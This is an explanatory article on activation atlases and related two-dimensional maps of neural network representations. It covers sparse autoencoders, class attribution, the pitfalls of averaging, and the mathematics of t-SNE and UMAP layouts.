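# Activation atlases and two-dimensional maps of what neural networks represent

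## Activations, representation spaces and the reason for drawing maps of them

An activation atlas is a picture of what one layer of an image-recognition network has learned to represent. It is one of several kinds of two-dimensional map that researchers draw of the inside of neural networks. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers on the way to its answer. The raw numbers mean nothing to a human reader, and there are far too many to go through one at a time, so researchers place many of the lists on a plane, with similar ones close together, and mark each region with an image, a few examples or a short label. They first drew these maps for vision models, in the 2010s, and now draw them for language models too.

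### One patch of one image

The standard example is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* and entered it in that year's contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It takes a colour image 224 pixels on a side and returns a score for each of 1,000 classes, such as "fireboat" or "grey whale". It computes these scores in stages called layers, each working on the output of the one before. The layer called mixed4c, about halfway through, outputs a grid of 14 by 14 positions, with 512 numbers at each position. Each position covers a patch of the image that overlaps the neighbouring patches. A photograph of a dog on a beach therefore yields 196 lists of 512 numbers at this layer, including one for the patch around an ear and another for a patch of wet sand.

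A neuron is the unit that produces one of those 512 numbers. It takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using weights set by training, and replaces a negative result with zero. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position of the grid. Mixed4c therefore has 512 neurons, each of which produces 196 values per image.

The 512 numbers for one patch are its activation vector. The layer's representation space has one axis for each neuron, 512 in this case, and every activation vector is a point in it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a direction in this space as a linear combination, or weighted sum, of neurons. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

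To compare two vectors a and b, researchers often use their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores length, so a faint and a strong version of the same pattern count as identical. InceptionV1's neurons never output negative numbers, so the similarity of two of its activation vectors is always between 0 and 1.

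The network's last layer produces 1,000 raw scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A mapmaker can estimate which logit an activation raises and label the activation's region of the map with that class.

### Why one image or one neuron at a time gives no overview

Feature visualization optimizes an image to produce a chosen pattern of activation. It can turn each of the 196 vectors into a small picture, and the resulting grid shows how the network represents each part of the photograph. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019) point out the limitation that the grid covers only one input. A million images would give 196 million vectors at mixed4c alone.

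Neurons seem more manageable because their number is fixed. InceptionV1 has around 10,000, according to the introduction to a series of articles on neural circuits in the journal Distill, and the collaboration behind the series proposed studying them one by one. But *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) found that displaying even the hundreds of detectors in a single layer can overwhelm a user, without splitting them up by position in the image.

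A bigger problem than the number of neurons is that networks rarely use one in isolation. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, because a reader who knows all 26 letters has still not seen an English word. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) also points out that several neurons fire together to represent one concept. Even if each of the 512 neurons could only be on or off, there would be 2⁵¹² combinations. Photographs will only ever produce a tiny fraction of these, and a catalogue of neurons doesn't show which.

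Some neurons, called polysemantic, also respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in the layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its feature visualizations show whiskers and shiny bonnets separately rather than some shared shape. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

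Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are. Olah and colleagues, who estimate that they have spent thousands of hours studying neurons, believe that the typical neuron in a vision model, or failing that some other direction, is understandable. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites less encouraging results, including a 2013 study that found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations, and a 2020 study that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Part of the disagreement may be due to the kind of network studied, since neurons with one clear meaning seem to be much rarer in large language models than in image classifiers.

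### Two early layouts

*t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* (Karpathy, 2014) gives a global view of a network's representation space. Karpathy ran 50,000 ImageNet validation images through a convolutional network and kept a code for each whole image, consisting of the 4,096 numbers from a late layer called fc7. He then placed the images on a plane with t-SNE, a layout method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Images with similar codes land side by side, forming groups of similar photographs. A second version fills every cell of a square grid with the image nearest to it, which leaves no gaps but stretches the corners, because the t-SNE layout is roughly round.

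A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances between 4,096-dimensional codes, so Karpathy drew a third version with "seams" between adjacent images. The seams are bright red where the two full codes are far apart and black where they are close. None of the versions shows why the network gives two images similar codes. The photographs contain colour, texture and background all at once, and any of these could be the reason.

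Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, worked on the opposite scale, one neuron at a time. Their starting point was that a single optimized image for, say, the "bell pepper" output tends to mix bits of red, green and cut peppers into one implausible object. So they first sorted the real images into types:

1. They took the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and computed each one's 4,096-number code at fc7.
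2. They reduced each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then to two with t-SNE.
3. They split the resulting layout into ten clusters with the k-means algorithm.
4. For each cluster they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre and started the optimization from that blurred average instead of from random noise.

Separate pictures for the "bell pepper" neuron showed one red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Pictures for the "grocery store" neuron showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park.

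For neurons in hidden layers, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images, out of 50,000, that excite the neuron most. These results were harder to interpret. One neuron responds to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. It may represent "something underwater", or the clusters may have been too coarse to separate its meanings, and two further methods they tried did not settle which. More generally, the user chooses the number of clusters, so a request for ten returns ten whether or not the neuron responds to ten kinds of image. The clustering also runs on the two-dimensional t-SNE layout, so any distortion t-SNE introduces carries over into the clusters.

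*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this idea to language models. It breaks down what activates a neuron into small units of meaning, clusters them, and then revises an explanation of each cluster by checking it against the neuron's actual activations. The resulting explanations track those activations better than explanations written in a single pass.

Karpathy's layout covers a whole dataset but shows only the inputs, while the pictures made by Nguyen and colleagues are generated from the network but cover only one neuron. The activation atlas combines the two approaches by laying out activation vectors from many images and showing a feature visualization of the average vector in each small region.

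### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

One likely reason that different groups of images activate the same neuron is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues traced a case in InceptionV1, where a neuron in mixed4c detects cars from wheels low in the patch and windows above them. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

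A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network that stores extra features by using directions that aren't perpendicular. In this literature, a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. The network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, it kept only the two most important, at right angles. When they were rarely active, it stored more features at smaller angles. Five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, and neighbours have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so each active feature also registers weakly as the ones beside it. The network can filter out much of this interference by setting negative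 values to zero.

These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample in which a network with one on-off neuron must predict which of four equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words) comes next. If the neuron fires only for the first token, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

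A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to undo superposition. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder works out how much of each dictionary entry is present, and the decoder adds the entries back up:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The matrix E and the offsets b and c come from training, as do the vectors d₁ to dₘ. The list f has one number for each of the m dictionary entries, and most of them should be zero for any given x. Each entry, with the inputs that activate it, is an SAE feature, and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Training minimizes

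‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where the first term rewards an accurate copy and the second penalizes using many features at once. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries on a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 entries and 8 billion activation vectors as data. There are variants. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, drops the penalty and simply keeps the 32 largest values of f.

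For example, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes a neuron in an early layer that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE splits it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a heavier sparsity penalty. The third feature's peak activation shrank, and those of the two single-orientation features grew. The split therefore looks right, but the features an SAE finds depend on a setting the researcher picks. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a network is really made of such features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact.

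### What a point on the map stands for

A dot on one of these maps may represent the activation vector from one input, a neuron or SAE feature, or a written explanation of a neuron or feature. These maps can look much alike, but people use them to answer different questions.

When the dots are activation vectors, as in Karpathy's layout and in activation atlases, the map shows which inputs the network represents similarly and how often each kind occurs in the sample, because more common kinds take up more space. Most patches of most photographs are background, which is why both Gorton and Bozoukov weighted their SAE training towards patches with large activations.

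A map whose dots are SAE features shows the dictionary, with each feature appearing once, however rarely it is active. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) describe mapping features instead of activations as a move from the model's activation space to its space of atomic concepts. Position usually comes from the decoder directions, so features whose directions have a high cosine similarity are placed close together. Bozoukov laid out decoder directions from mixed4b and mixed4c with UMAP, a layout method based on a graph of nearest neighbours, and in both layers the animal features formed a ring around the others. Such a map can suggest that two features have related roles, but it cannot show that any image activates both. Single neurons have to be compared some other way, because their axes are all perpendicular and every pair has a cosine similarity of zero.

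A language model usually writes the text used for the third sort of map. The Alignment Forum post *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes a procedure in which GPT-4 reads five text fragments and suggests when the feature is active, and a second model tests the suggestion by predicting the feature's activations on other fragments. A mapmaker can then convert the explanations to vectors with a text-embedding model and lay those out. This helps readers find all the features described as being about a topic such as contract law. However, the distances are between descriptions, as measured by a different model, and two features with near-identical labels may have unrelated decoder directions. Readers can't always tell which sort of map they are looking at. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) show 16,384 labelled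 features of a language model in a UMAP layout but do not state whether the positions come from the directions or from the labels.

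## How an activation atlas is built

Carter and colleagues built their atlases of InceptionV1 one layer at a time, in six steps:

1. They ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network and kept one activation vector per image, from a random position away from the edges.
2. They used UMAP to give each vector a position on a plane, with similar vectors close together.
3. They drew a square grid over the plane.
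4. For each cell, they averaged the original activation vectors of the points inside it.
5. They used feature visualization to make an image for each average.
6. They drew each image in its cell, in some versions making it larger where the cell held more vectors.

The layout determines only which vectors share a cell and where that cell sits. Step 4 averages the vectors in the full representation space, so a layout error affects a cell's average only by grouping the wrong vectors together.

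Taking one vector per image keeps the number of vectors manageable while still covering a million different photographs, but it usually misses small objects. An object that covers two of mixed4c's 196 positions has roughly a one in a hundred chance of being selected.

An atlas can only show activations that the sampled images produce. Carter and colleagues used the training set because they wanted to see what the network had learned to recognize. Someone interested in how it handles sketches would have to sample sketches. The researchers found that 100,000 activations were often enough. That is probably true for common patterns, but a pattern that occurs in one patch in 100,000 would appear about ten times in the full sample of one million and about once in the smaller sample.

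*Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces the method for mixed4c, uses 100,000 activation vectors. It runs UMAP with cosine similarity, so the layout ignores the vectors' lengths, and divides the result into a 20 by 20 grid, which averages 250 points per cell. The code leaves a cell blank if it holds ten or fewer points, which removes unreliable averages but also any rare pattern that sits on its own. It also moves the most outlying points in to the edge of the frame, so a border cell can mix vectors that UMAP had placed far apart.

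The same steps work on other networks. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, made 15-by-15 atlases of small image classifiers, using a late layer that has a single activation vector for the whole image. They also tried an untrained network with random weights. Its activations formed no clusters under UMAP, and the pictures were uninterpretable. This control suggests that the method doesn't produce recognizable pictures from just any network. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, adapted the procedure to a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, that classifies microscope images of tissue. They used t-SNE for the layout.

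### What averaging does to a cell

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and a cell holds 100 activation vectors. Sixty of them are (1, 0), from patches of fur, and forty are (0, 1), from patches of grass. Their mean is (0.6, 0.4), and its length is about 0.72. The mean's cosine similarity is 0.6 / 0.72 ≈ 0.83 with the fur vectors and 0.4 / 0.72 ≈ 0.55 with the grass vectors.

If a cell contains two groups of activation vectors, such as one from fur and one from grass, and no vector points in the direction of their mean, the cell's picture may match neither group. It might show something like furry grass, which a reader could easily take for something the network has learned to detect, although no photograph in the sample produced that activation.

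More groups make the problem worse. If a cell contains k equally large groups of vectors, with all vectors the same length and the groups perpendicular to one another, the cosine similarity between the mean and each group is 1/√k, which is 0.5 for four groups and about 0.32 for ten.

One can find such cells with little computation by scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging, then squaring the length of each cell's mean. The result equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors in the cell, counting each vector's pairing with itself. In the example it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while a cell of identical vectors would score 1. The size of a cell in the published atlas reflects how many vectors were averaged, not how alike they were.

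A finer grid can separate the fur from the grass if the layout puts them in different halves of the cell, but not if it mixes them together. Carter and colleagues compare choosing the grid size to choosing the bin width of a histogram. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary and warn that the wrong size can hide important features in the averages. Distill's interactive atlas lets the reader choose a grid from 20 by 20 to 320 by 320, or have the size set automatically. The finest grid has 102,400 cells, so each cell holds fewer than ten of the million vectors on average, and its picture depends on only a handful of patches.

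### Why a grid and not a clustering algorithm

Grouping the vectors in the original space would avoid mixing caused by the layout. The k-means algorithm does this by choosing k centres and assigning each vector to the nearest one. Spherical k-means uses angles instead of distances, and DBSCAN groups points in dense regions and sets isolated points aside. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the centres such an algorithm finds lie close to groups of real activations, whereas the average of a grid cell may not.

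The researchers tried all three clustering algorithms but returned to the grid because the pictures made from cluster centres were "subjectively worse and less interpretable", and because a grid lets readers zoom in to smaller cells while everything stays in place. With k-means, the groups from a run with 1,600 centres need not fit inside the groups from a run with 400.

The argument from zooming holds, since it follows from how grids work. The argument from picture quality is weaker. Carter and colleagues judged the pictures themselves and give no measurements. A legible picture can also be a poor summary of its cell, as the furry grass shows. A more direct test is how much of the variation among the vectors the group averages capture:

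explained variance = 1 − Σ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here xᵢ is an activation vector, mᵢ is the average of its group and x̄ is the average of all the vectors. K-means looks for the division into k groups that makes this number as large as possible. A grid with k occupied cells is one such division, so it can't give a higher number than the best k-means solution, although the algorithm doesn't always find that solution. *stefanhex's shortform* reports a weekend experiment in which k-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance in a set of activations, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders, but warns that the result is not carefully vetted.

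Clustering in the original space can also produce mixed pictures. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) argue that averaging within a layout may introduce errors where the layout distorts neighbourhoods, so they use DBSCAN on the original vectors. But one of their clusters in the layer mixed5a contains both birds and dogs, and its average picture looks like the left side of a bird's face combined with the right side of a dog's.

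Picture quality can be measured. Gustav and colleagues asked four pathologists to name the tissue or cancer type in atlas pictures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for nine tissue types, 0.82 for broad groups of cancers and 0.11 for finer subtypes. They tested only pictures from a t-SNE grid. Repeating the task with pictures from k-means clusters of the same layer would test Carter and colleagues' preference.

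### The class label of a cell

Each cell also carries the name of the class it most supports. To find it, Carter and colleagues estimate how much each activation vector h contributes to the logit of each class c:

attribution to c = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The gradient ∇ₕ logit_c gives the rate at which the logit for class c rises as each neuron's activation rises. Multiplying each rate by the neuron's activation and adding the products gives one number for each class, so each activation vector has a list of 1,000 numbers. The cell's attribution is the average of these lists over all its vectors, and the class with the largest average becomes the label. The picture and the label come from separate averages. The label names the class that the cell is evidence for, which may not be what the picture shows. For example, some cells that show bare ground are labeled "ant".

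The formula is a linear approximation, because it assumes that the logit keeps changing at the same rate all the way down to zero activation. At mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, this is true, since only averaging and weighted sums remain. In earlier layers it is not. Suppose that the later layers compute max(0, a + b − 2), where a is the activation at one patch and b the activation at its neighbour:

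| a | b | Output | Attribution to a | Actual drop if a becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same activation at the first patch but different attributions, because the neighbouring patch differs. In the third row the estimate is three times too large.

InceptionV1's max-pooling steps pass on only the largest value in each small window, so that value receives the whole gradient and the attributions become noisy. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, from which Carter and colleagues took the method, reduces the noise by dividing the gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations.

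Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, tested how well the approximation works overall. For 20 random classes and every ImageNet validation image, they summed activation times gradient across a whole layer and compared the total with the logit. In several networks, the two correlated almost perfectly for most layers, but much less well for very early layers and raw pixels. This is encouraging for atlases of middle and late layers. However, the total can be correct even when the amounts attributed to individual patches are wrong, and a cell's label depends on those amounts.

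Early layers have another problem, which would remain even if the approximation were exact. A patch of plain texture can belong to almost anything, so it supports different classes in different photographs. These effects largely cancel when averaged over a cell. All 1,000 entries end up close to zero, and the largest is only slightly larger than the others, so the label is nearly arbitrary. Carter and colleagues caution that labels can be somewhat chaotic even in parts of mixed4c.

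### Atlases for one class or two

A full atlas is poorly suited to studying a single class because most of its cells have little to do with that class. One remedy is to set each picture's opacity by its attribution to the class. A class activation atlas also discards the irrelevant activations and computes a new layout for the rest.

Carter and colleagues filter activations for a chosen class in two ways. Filtering by rank keeps an activation only if it supports that class more than any other. Filtering by magnitude keeps the activations with the largest attribution to the class, even if they support another class more. For example, an activation from a watery background might add 0.2 to "snorkel" and less to every other class, while one from a fish adds 1.5 to "snorkel" but 3 to a class of fish. Filtering by rank would keep only the water activation, while filtering by magnitude would keep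 the fish activation and might drop the water one. Rank is better for finding weak evidence specific to a class, and magnitude is better for finding things that tend to appear alongside it.

For these smaller atlases, Carter and colleagues generally got better results from t-SNE than from UMAP. They suspect this is because the data are much sparser, but they did not test the explanation. The data are sparser because each activation has only one top class, so the rank filter divides a million activations among 1,000 classes and leaves about 1,000 for the average class. Starting from 100,000 would leave about 100, so the smaller sample that often suffices for a full atlas may be too small here. *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, the published version of the study by Gustav and colleagues, instead justifies t-SNE on the grounds that it shows local neighbourhoods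 and gradual transitions, but notes that the layout does not show exact global distances.

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues replace one axis of the layout. The horizontal position of an activation is the difference between its attributions to the two classes, such as "snorkel" and "scuba diver", and t-SNE arranges similar activations along the vertical axis. The horizontal axis therefore has a definite meaning, unlike either axis of an ordinary atlas. Under the softmax function, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their logits:

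log(p₁ / p₂) = logit₁ − logit₂

Horizontal position therefore estimates how much more an activation supports one class than the other. An activation that supports both classes strongly and equally appears in the middle, as does one that supports neither.

Hamblin and colleagues make a similar atlas for a single feature inside the network. They start from 100,000 training images and keep the 10,000 with the strongest combined effects on the feature, whether positive or negative. UMAP then arranges the images by how much each neuron in an earlier layer raises or lowers the feature. Neighbours on this map affect the feature through similar neurons, whereas neighbours in a class activation atlas have similar activations.

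### Combinations, running time and alignment

An activation vector combines the activations of many neurons, but an atlas does not show how they are combined. A patch showing a wet dog may share some active neurons with dry dogs and others with lakes, but it gets only one position on the plane, so it cannot be next to both unless dogs and lakes are themselves close together. Carter and colleagues note that atlases therefore help little with thinking about new combinations. They vaguely suspected that some form of matrix factorization, which breaks vectors into sums of shared parts, could recover part of this structure. Sparse autoencoders are based on much the same idea.

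Building an atlas can take from several minutes to several hours. Each picture requires its own optimization, with 512 steps in the notebook and 8,192 in the work of Gustav and colleagues, so the computing time for this stage grows with the number of occupied cells. Doubling the number of cells along each side can quadruple it.

Atlases of different layers also do not line up. The layout method handles each layer separately, so dog faces may appear at the top left for one layer and at the bottom right for the next. Atlases of two slightly different networks do not line up either, and Carter and colleagues considered this one reason atlases were not yet much use to researchers trying to improve a model.

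## How t-SNE and UMAP place points on a plane

The second step in building an atlas is to give every activation vector a position on a plane. t-SNE and UMAP both do this in two stages. They first convert the distances between vectors into a strength for each pair of neighbours, then move the points around the plane until the strengths computed from their positions are close to the original strengths. To compare the two methods, take a point with three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3.

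### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It starts with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve centred on each point xᵢ. The height of the curve at another point xⱼ, divided by the total height at all the other points, is the probability that j is a neighbour of i:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every point k except i. The bandwidth σᵢ sets the width of the curve. With a bandwidth of 1, the heights at the three neighbours are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. Dividing each height by their total, 0.753, gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

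Adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change the neighbours' probabilities, because the extra factor cancels. Neighbours at distances 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, whose squares are each 100 larger, also get 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) to prove theorems about how far t-SNE can misrepresent clusters.

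The user does not set the bandwidths directly but chooses a perplexity, which is 2 to the power H, where

H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Perplexity is a smooth count of neighbours. It equals 3 if three neighbours are equally likely and 1 if a single neighbour has all the probability. In the example it is about 1.7. For each point, t-SNE searches for the bandwidth that gives the requested perplexity. A perplexity of 2 would need a bandwidth of about 1.16, and the probabilities would become 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04. The curves are therefore narrower for points in dense regions than for points in sparse ones.

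The probabilities p(j|i) and p(i|j) usually differ, since j can be the closest point to i while having many closer neighbours of its own. t-SNE therefore averages them, and divides by the number of points n so that the values for all pairs add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

On the plane, where point i has position yᵢ, the similarity of a pair comes from a different curve, a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

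qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

C = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The loss penalises the two kinds of error very differently. If the layout separates two points that are neighbours in the original data, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to the loss. If it puts together two points that are far apart in the original data, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the pair contributes −0.02. The second error is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others.

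Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient for point i is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Each step moves the points against the gradient. A pair moves closer together if p is larger than q and further apart if p is smaller.

In the first steps, t-SNE multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Attraction then outweighs repulsion, so similar points gather into tight clumps, and the empty space between the clumps lets the clumps move past one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for 50 steps. Modern implementations use a factor of 12 for 250 steps (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020, *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*).

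### Why the curve on the plane has a heavy tail

An earlier method, SNE, used a Gaussian on the plane as well. This causes trouble because a plane has too little room. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only four. A point in a ten-dimensional cloud can therefore have far more moderately distant neighbours than will fit in the matching ring on the plane. Placing the closest neighbours at the right distance forces most of the others too far out. Under SNE, each of these exerts a slight inward pull, and together the pulls crush the layout towards the centre. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

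The Student t curve falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian, so two points must be much farther apart to have a small similarity. In the example, the probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 are in the ratio 1 to 0.22 to 0.018. A Gaussian on the plane reproduces that ratio with distances proportional to 1, 2 and 3. With the Student t curve, if the nearest neighbour is at distance 1, the others must be at about 2.8 and 10.4 (ignoring symmetrization and all other points). This makes room for the moderately distant points and allows gaps to open between clusters. But the width of a gap on a t-SNE map is not proportional to the distance in the representation space, even when the optimization works perfectly.

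### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville derive UMAP from algebraic topology in *UMAP* (2018), but they also describe what it computes in terms of a weighted graph. The algorithm finds the k nearest neighbours of every point and gives each a weight:

w(i→j) = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / sᵢ)

Here d is the distance and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, which always gets a weight of 1. All points outside the k nearest get a weight of zero. In the example, subtracting the nearest distance leaves 0, 1 and 2, and with a scale sᵢ of 1 the weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Neighbours at distances 101, 102 and 103 would get the same weights.

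The scale has the same role as the bandwidth in t-SNE. UMAP searches for the scale that makes the weights of the k neighbours add up to log₂ k. For three neighbours the sum should be 1.58, slightly more than the 1.50 in the example, so the scale would rise to about 1.13 and the weights would become 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

The weights in the two directions again differ, and UMAP merges them with a fuzzy union:

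wᵢⱼ = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j) w(j→i)

If each weight were the independent probability that its edge exists, this would be the probability that at least one of the two edges exists. Two weights of 0.37 combine to 0.60. If i is among j's neighbours but j is not among i's, the edge keeps its full weight, whereas t-SNE's averaging would halve it.

On the plane, the similarity of a pair at distance D is

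vᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a D²ᵇ)

with a ≈ 1.6 and b ≈ 0.9 by default. Böhm and colleagues found that setting both to 1, which gives the same curve as in t-SNE, makes little difference to the picture. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

−Σ [wᵢⱼ log vᵢⱼ + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log(1 − vᵢⱼ)]

The first term pulls connected points together and the second pushes unconnected ones apart. Each pair contributes least to the loss when vᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ, so the ideal similarities on the plane for the three neighbours in the example would be 1, 0.37 and 0.14.

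### What negative sampling changes

A million activation vectors form about 500 billion pairs, and under this loss the two points in almost every pair repel each other. UMAP computes only a sample of these forces. It picks edges with a probability equal to their weight and pulls the two ends together. After each pull, it pushes one end away from a few randomly chosen points (five by default), a step called negative sampling. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) notes that the random points stay where they are.

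UMAP's negative sampling changes what the algorithm minimizes on average, whereas random sampling in machine learning usually only adds noise. With a million points and 15 neighbours each, the full loss has roughly 67,000 repulsions for every attraction, but UMAP applies only five per attraction.

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the loss that this procedure really minimizes, after a small change to the algorithm that hardly affects its output. The attraction is as published, but the weight 1 − wᵢⱼ on the repulsion becomes

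rᵢⱼ = (dᵢ + dⱼ) m / 2n

where dᵢ is the sum of the weights of the edges at point i, usually close to log₂ k, and m is the number of random points per pull. On a dataset of gene activity in worm cells, the published repulsion weight averages 0.9999, while the actual one is never above 0.0043. The ideal similarity of a pair on the plane is now wᵢⱼ / (wᵢⱼ + rᵢⱼ). For a million points with default settings, r is about 0.00002. The ideal similarities for the three neighbours in the example are then no longer 1, 0.37 and 0.14 but all above 0.999.

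In effect, UMAP uses information about which points are neighbours and discards nearly everything about how close they are. Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by inverting the weights in the worm data, so that the furthest of each point's neighbours counted most. The layout looked much the same, and they thought it was, if anything, slightly better. The exact weights matter little in t-SNE too. When Böhm and colleagues gave equal weight to all of a point's 15 nearest neighbours, the layout was almost identical to the standard one.

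In a second test, Damrich and Hamprecht used data that was already two-dimensional, 1,000 points scattered evenly over a flat ring, and started UMAP from the correct layout. UMAP still shrank the band of the ring almost to a line, because every pair of neighbours has an ideal similarity close to 1. Thin strands in other UMAP layouts can arise in the same way.

UMAP would not necessarily be better with its published loss. Böhm and colleagues wrote a version that computes all the repulsions, and these overwhelmed the layout. They regard negative sampling as a lucky accident. Damrich and Hamprecht conjecture that it works because total attraction and total repulsion end up about equal.

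The weaker repulsion also explains why UMAP draws tighter clusters than t-SNE, with more white space between them. Böhm and colleagues got a layout much like UMAP's on 70,000 images of handwritten digits by running t-SNE with its attraction multiplied by about 4 throughout, not just in the early steps. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact relation. t-SNE divides each similarity by the total over all pairs, which is about 100n for these digits. UMAP's procedure is close to dividing by a fixed constant, n(n − 1)/2m, which is about 7,000n here. Neighbours have to move much closer together to match the larger constant.

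Stronger attraction can preserve large-scale structure but lose local detail. Böhm and colleagues generated a chain of 20 clusters of points in 50 dimensions. Standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters but lost their order, while t-SNE with its attraction multiplied by 30 recovered the chain and almost hid the clusters. On the digits, standard t-SNE kept 34% of each point's nearest neighbours, compared with 12% when attraction was multiplied by 4. UMAP also kept close to 12%. Carter and colleagues used UMAP for their full atlases and t-SNE for most of their class atlases, so the amounts of white space in the two kinds of atlas aren't comparable.

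### What the settings do

Perplexity in t-SNE and the number of neighbours in UMAP determine how large a neighbourhood the layout takes into account. Van der Maaten and Hinton report that t-SNE's results are fairly robust for perplexities from 5 to 50. Modern implementations consider three times as many neighbours as the perplexity, so the usual default of 30 gives 90 neighbours per point. UMAP's default is 15. Low values bring out fine detail but can break a continuous cloud into pieces, while high values show broad structure but blur the detail. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP with few neighbours on points drawn at random from a solid cube, which contains no clusters, it produced apparent structure out of sampling noise.

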